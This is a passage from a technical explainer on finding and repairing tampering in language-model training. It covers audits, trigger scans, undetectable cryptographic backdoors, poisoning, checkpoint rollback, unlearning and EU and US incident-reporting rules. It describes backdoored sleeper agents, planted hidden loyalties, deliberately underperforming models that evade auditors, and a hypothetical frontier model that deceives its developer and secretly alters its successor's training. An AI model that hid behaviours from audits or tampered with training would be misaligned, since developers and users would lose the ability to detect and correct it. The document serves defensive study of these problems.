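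If the earlier checkpoint already contains the backdoor, both models will respond to the trigger in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal it. The developer should therefore use a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering, or an unrelated model. A high score doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the model. The researchers found signs of political censorship in Qwen2.5 this way, for instance, and a company may choose to censor its own model.

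### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators try to find a model's hidden objective without hints from the people who planted it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes in four attempts are consistent with rates from about 19% to 99%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by contrast, auditors who could only converse with models could not reliably identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

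Human audits are slow, and a team cannot repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for AI agents to audit. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. They then used two methods to train all the models not to confess.

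The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable one might do better. It could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Public chat services don't normally allow this.

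The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose the method that is hardest to audit.

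Reading a model's activations helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts through conversation, but in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to admit to bad behaviour it didn't have. This could mislead the investigator, whose overall success fell to 22.3%. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they are given.

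Repeating an audit improves the chance of finding a planted behaviour, but by less than it would if the audits were independent. Five independent audits, each with a 22% chance of success, would have a 71% chance of at least one success. In practice, a behaviour that escapes one audit will often escape the others for the same reason. Five audits would also produce up to 50 guesses, most of them wrong. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report tampering in a clean model. The planted behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find.

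Conversation alone mostly failed to reveal the hidden loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in a model, so a developer should give auditors access to the weights and training data if it can.

| Method | Access the tester needs | Models used in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations while the model runs, and a triggering prompt | Artificial: Anthropic's own sleeper agents |
| Trigger search | The model's files | Artificial: 47 backdoored models, two of them made by other people |
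| Activation comparison | The model's files and a clean reference model | Mostly artificial, plus censorship in publicly released models |
| Audit by conversation | Permission to send messages and, for the best tools, to control how the model's text begins | Artificial: 56 models with planted behaviours |

None of these experiments used a backdoor from a real attack.

### Backdoors that no test can find

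If standard cryptography is secure, some backdoors are impossible to find by testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on sample applications, but the company can plant a backdoor that the bank will never find this way.

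In the first construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature that only someone with the secret key can make. The signature could be placed in insignificant details of an application, such as the last few digits of the amount. If it is valid, the classifier approves the loan. The bank would in effect have to forge a signature to find any application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works with any classifier, and the backdoor can survive further training. However, the guarantee covers only testers who see nothing but the classifier's answers, because someone who could read the weights might notice the extra check.

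The second construction can go undetected even by a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Assuming certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier. An auditor who repeated the training with the same random numbers would get the same weights and find nothing wrong. Whoever checks a run should therefore supply the random numbers or help generate them.

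These results rule out any test that could certify every possible classifier as clean using a realistic amount of computing power. They don't show that a backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The second proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, and nobody has extended it to language models trained in the usual way. It also concerns only testing before use, so people might still notice the harm when somebody uses the backdoor.

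An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Suppose the attacker uses m examples, each marked by whether it should set off the backdoor, and the trained model then responds correctly to new triggers. The training process has learned the rule from those m examples, so a defender with m similar examples could run the same process and learn it too.

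Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with as much data reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing on new lists, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

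The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggering prompts, which a tester usually lacks before an attack. It concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, so it is most useful to someone who has found a few triggers and wants to block the rest. It doesn't cover attackers who write directly to the weights or choose the random numbers. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Access to stored weights and to the random numbers therefore needs stricter control than testing alone would suggest.

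### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Most flags will be false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and one model in 500 is tampered. In a collection of 100,000 models:

| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,996 | 2,176 |
| Passed | 20 | 97,804 | 97,824 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

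Only 180 of the 2,176 flagged models have been tampered with, so about 8% of flags are correct. The 90% figure is close to what the Microsoft scanner achieved on fixed-sentence backdoors, the easiest kind for it to find.

The same flag is much more likely to be correct if there are other reasons to suspect tampering. If a developer has found malware on a training machine and thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody altered the model, a flag from this scanner raises that chance to 83%. The developer should therefore take a single flag very seriously, even though a site that scans every public upload should expect mostly false alarms.

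A flag should delay a model's release until someone has confirmed or explained it. If the scanner produced a possible trigger, the tester can try it on new prompts in both the suspect model and a trusted model of the same family, since a strange string can confuse a clean model too. If there is no possible trigger, a second method can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, a flag from both would be correct 80% of the time. Real scanners may share mistakes, so the second should rely on different evidence. For example, a comparison of checkpoints could follow a trigger search.

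The tester should also run the same check on earlier checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared. If it appeared during preference training, for example, investigators can start with the labels and the reward model. Even a confirmed trigger may be authorised, because some developers insert triggers as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft found that its scanner may miss such fingerprints.

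In the example, a clean result reduces the chance of tampering from one in 500 to about one in 4,900, assuming the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers use. If attackers design backdoors to avoid the scanner and it catches only 40%, the chance falls to about one in 820. If a break-in had raised the chance of tampering to 10%, a clean result from a scanner that catches 90% would still leave a chance of about 1.1%, which may be too high for a model that writes code for banks or government agencies.

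A clean result should come with a record of the test method, the kinds of backdoor that method can find, the tester's access to the model, and the hash of the tested model. If anyone fine-tunes the model afterwards, the result no longer applies and the developer needs to test the new version.

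## What to do when tampering is found

A developer that confirms tampering has to assume that somebody may still have access and that any further training may be wasted. The order of the first steps matters because some of them can destroy evidence needed later.

1. Pause the run without switching off the machines, and stop serving any model that may have come from it.
2. Copy memory, disks, logs and checkpoints to write-once storage that no suspect can reach.
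3. Replace every key and password the intruder could have used, all at the same time.
4. Find the first altered item, and the last date on which records show that everything was intact.
5. List every model and dataset that depends on anything altered since that date.
6. Choose a repair for each of them.
7. Test the repaired models, using people who did not carry out the repair.
8. Report to regulators, and warn customers and suppliers.

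Some legal deadlines start long before step 8, so staff should write down when they first had good reason to suspect tampering.

Staff should copy memory early because malicious code, or the poisoned examples it makes, may exist only there. They also have to copy a suspect machine before wiping it to test for faulty hardware. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the Act requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could obscure the cause of an incident. Article 73 covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, but the rule is sensible for both.

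Copying evidence and cutting off access can conflict, since an intruder who still has a working account can delete logs while staff are copying them. A developer with a separate log server already has a safe copy and can cut off access immediately. If the intruder may be an employee, a small group should investigate over a private channel, because the suspect might otherwise attend the group's meetings, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did.

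### Dating the first alteration

If the developer recorded a hash of every file each day, staff can find the day a file changed in 60 days of records with about six comparisons. They check the middle day, then repeat this on the half that contains the change. This works only if the file stayed altered. An attacker who restored the original after each use would leave matching hashes on most days, so staff also need the access logs.

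Testing old checkpoints for the bad behaviour dates the tampering less exactly. A model may train on poisoned data for some time before its behaviour changes, so the first checkpoint that shows the bad behaviour gives only the latest date the tampering could have begun.

### How much training is lost

If records show that the data, code and settings were intact until the tampering began, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint saved before then and repeat the training from that point. For example, if tampering began just after staff saved the day 30 checkpoint and they discovered it on day 60, the developer could restart from day 30.

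| Checkpoints kept | Last one before the tampering | Days of training lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Day 30 | 30 |
| Every 7 days | Day 28 | 32 |
| Every 20 days | Day 20 | 40 |
| Every 40 days | None | 60 |
| Every day, but only the latest five | None | 60 |

In general, if staff find the tampering on day d, records prove that everything was intact until day v, and the developer keeps a checkpoint every s days, the loss is

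d − s · ⌊v/s⌋,

where ⌊v/s⌋ is v/s rounded down. The formula uses v, not the true start of the tampering, because a developer can't rely on a checkpoint that it can't show to be clean. If records cover only the first 20 days, weekly checkpoints allow a return to day 14 and the loss is 46 days. With no records, all 60 days are suspect, even if a perfectly clean checkpoint from day 30 is sitting in storage.

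Keeping old checkpoints is cheap compared with repeating training. At $3 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPUs cost $720,000 a day. If the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, having daily rather than weekly checkpoints saves an average of three days of training, or about $2.2 million. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a checkpoint that can resume training takes roughly five terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, the extra copies would cost about $5,000 over a 60-day run, so they would be worth keeping even with a one in 400 chance of needing them. Finding the tampering sooner saves more, since each day of delay adds another day of training to repeat.

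Before resuming training from an earlier checkpoint, staff should compare its hash with the one recorded when it was saved, because an intruder with write access could have altered it since. They also need to remove the tampered data or code, or training will corrupt the model again.

### Choosing a repair

Going back 30 days is expensive, and a developer will be tempted by repairs that keep the current weights.

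| Repair | Days repeated in the example | What the developer must know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bad data and continue | 0 | Which data is bad | Some planted behaviours fade, others survive |
| Train against the behaviour | 0 | The behaviour, and any trigger | Works in some tests, but can leave a hidden backdoor |
| Unlearning | 0 | Which data is bad, at least in part | Varies by attack, mostly in image classifiers |
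| Return to an earlier checkpoint | 30 | When the tampering began | Removes everything learned since the checkpoint |
| Start again | 60 | Which data and code are bad | Fails if enough poison remains |

Whether a developer can fix a model by removing the bad data and continuing to train depends on what the attacker planted. Later training on clean data almost erased one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but not the one that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text. A developer that has just discovered tampering rarely knows which case it faces.

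Training against the behaviour is more direct. It worked on the language-switching backdoor, where the researchers knew exactly what to correct, but it taught some of the sleeper agents to hide their backdoors better. A developer should therefore keep some known triggers out of the retraining. If staff have found ten triggering prompts, they could train on five and test on the others. If the model still misbehaved on those, that would show it had only learned to behave on the first five.

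### Unlearning and data attribution

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of particular data, ideally giving the model that training without that data would have produced. Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a behaviour. One mathematical tool, the influence function, can help with both. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing one example z would change those weights by about

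(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. To trace a bad answer, the developer multiplies this change by the gradient of the loss on that answer. A large positive result means that the answer would have been less likely without z. To unlearn a set of examples, the developer adds up their changes and applies the total to the weights.

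The formula is hard to use on a language model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would need a matrix with 49 billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rare for large models. If 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule, removing any one changes very little, so each may get a low score. Staff also need an example of the bad behaviour before they can trace it.

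*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace poisoned images and then unlearn them. It cites earlier work showing that unlearning is harder when the developer has not found all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses this problem with a method that needs only some of the poisoned examples. The method reduced the average loss of accuracy from unlearning to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method it builds on.

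Unlearning can fail even when the developer knows exactly which data was poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a small image classifier, and assumed that the developer had already identified all the poisoned pictures. Their success still varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, kept the classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not when unlearning 5,000. These results give little reason to trust unlearning to remove a hidden loyalty from a large language model, where the bad behaviour is much harder to measure than a wrong label.

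Attackers can also exploit the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can choose training data that makes later unlearning take longer and use more computation. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists attacks in which someone prepares the training data so that a later request to unlearn some of it creates a backdoor. Developers should therefore investigate a supplier's or user's deletion request before they change the weights to fulfill it.

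For language models, the 2026 results are mixed, and they cover finding bad data more than removing its effects. An AI monitor could flag the poison behind Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, but no data defence reliably stopped Phantom Transfer. Records of who supplied each batch are a more dependable way to trace the poison, because they work even when the text looks harmless.

Schoepf and Foster point out that retraining from scratch also fails when unidentified poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. But this depends on how much poison is left. If staff found 90% of the 250 documents in the gibberish attack, the remaining 25 would probably be too few to work, since 100 had failed. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents, so finding 90% would leave about 50,000. That is 20 times the number at which a weaker version of their backdoor still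 occasionally worked.

Going back to a checkpoint from before the tampering avoids most of these problems, because those weights can't contain anything learned from it. This is the best repair when the records are good enough to support it. Unlearning and corrective training are more useful as temporary measures for a model that customers already depend on, while the developer trains a replacement.

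The choice of repair also affects how confident staff can be after a clean test result. If they think there is a 30% chance that corrective training failed, a clean result from a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors would reduce that to about 4%. If they instead restored a well-documented checkpoint and put the chance of failure at 2%, the same result would reduce that to about 0.2%.

### Models built on the tampered one

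Restoring the day 30 version repairs one model, but other models may have learned from the corrupted version since. Suppose that on day 40 one team used it to write fine-tuning data for model B, and another used it as a judge in training model C. Model C then wrote data for model D. Models B, C and D are all suspect, and restoring the original model doesn't change them.

Deleting suspicious answers from B's training data may not be enough. Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer both passed on preferences through text that looked unrelated to those preferences. A backdoor is probably harder to inherit than a general bias, because ordinary prompts rarely include the trigger, so the tampered model's answers rarely show the planted behaviour.

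Model C learned from the tampered model's scores. If the judge scored one company's products a point too high, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of a favourable answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. Replacing the judge does not necessarily undo this. If a later stage uses an honest reward but starts from the biased model, its optimal policy, with the same β, is proportional to

ρ · exp((r_biased + r_honest)/β),

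where ρ is the checkpoint from before the biased judge was used. The extra factor of 7.4 is still there, because the KL penalty now keeps the policy close to a model that already favours the company. The developer has to restart C from ρ, or at least measure the penalty from ρ. Otherwise the honest reward has to penalise the bias strongly enough to cancel it.

Derived models can also reintroduce the bias after a repair. This could happen if the developer returns the original model to day 30 but then trains it with graders or data from model C. Before restarting anything, staff should list all derived models, along with any code, data filters and test results that the tampered model produced.

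The developer can draw up that list quickly if it has stored the hash of the source checkpoint with every batch of generated data and recorded which judge each training run used. Without those records, it has to suspect everything it trained since day 30. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to describe how each model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate others, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories give that description in a report before release, and it is only high-level in places, so a developer still needs its own detailed records.

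A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall weights that outside users have downloaded. It can still publish the hashes of the affected files so that anyone who fine-tuned them knows to start again.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay and to provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the obligations start with the pre-training run, so they cover unreleased models.

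But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not require reporting of mere "incidents". Tampering that a developer discovers before anyone suffers harm is therefore probably not reportable under the Act alone. It might still be, because according to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, developing a model, as well as using it, can cause a serious incident.

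The code of practice goes further, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code is voluntary but that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Theft of weights counts as a serious breach, and the code's definition of theft includes mere access to securely stored weights by an unauthorised person. That definition would probably cover an intruder who overwrote a checkpoint, but not someone who published poisoned web text, which requires no access to the weights. An employee who misused legitimate access is a borderline case.

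The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks and submit a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the records for five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

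Under the code, a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, can oblige a signatory to update its existing risk report on a model. The code does not require a separate report of the near miss. A signatory also may not release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable, and that judgment would be hard to justify if the model had a known but unrepaired backdoor.

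### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, which will almost never be the case for tampering that staff find before release.

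An incident also counts, even if nobody is injured, when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer might have to report an incident in which an AI agent secretly altered its successor's training and hid the evidence, but the same change by an engineer would not be reportable.

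SB 53 also requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, but it does not require them to tell the state when that protection fails. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their published framework, which could matter if a developer hid a breach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Both states require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent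 risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report after giving that warning. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered more tampering than its replacement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the earlier version in December 2025 and the replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier version, as published by the New York State Senate, counted unauthorised access to weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

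The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a frontier developer that has signed the EU code. No court has tested them in a tampering case.

| What happened | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find poisoned data before release | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| An intruder alters unreleased weights and nobody is hurt | Probably within 5 days, under the code | No report | No report |
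| A frontier model tampers with training and deceives the developer | Possibly within 5 days, under the code | Within 15 days, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| An intruder alters the weights of a released model, and somebody dies as a result | Within 5 days for the breach and 10 for the death, under the code | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

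Illinois will also regulate frontier developers from the start of 2027. Its SB 315 adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An auditor who asked for access logs might learn of tampering that the developer had no duty to report.

A developer should warn the affected supplier and its other customers even if no law requires it, because the same poisoned batch or malicious package may already be in another company's training run. A useful warning includes the hashes of the bad files and the dates they were available.
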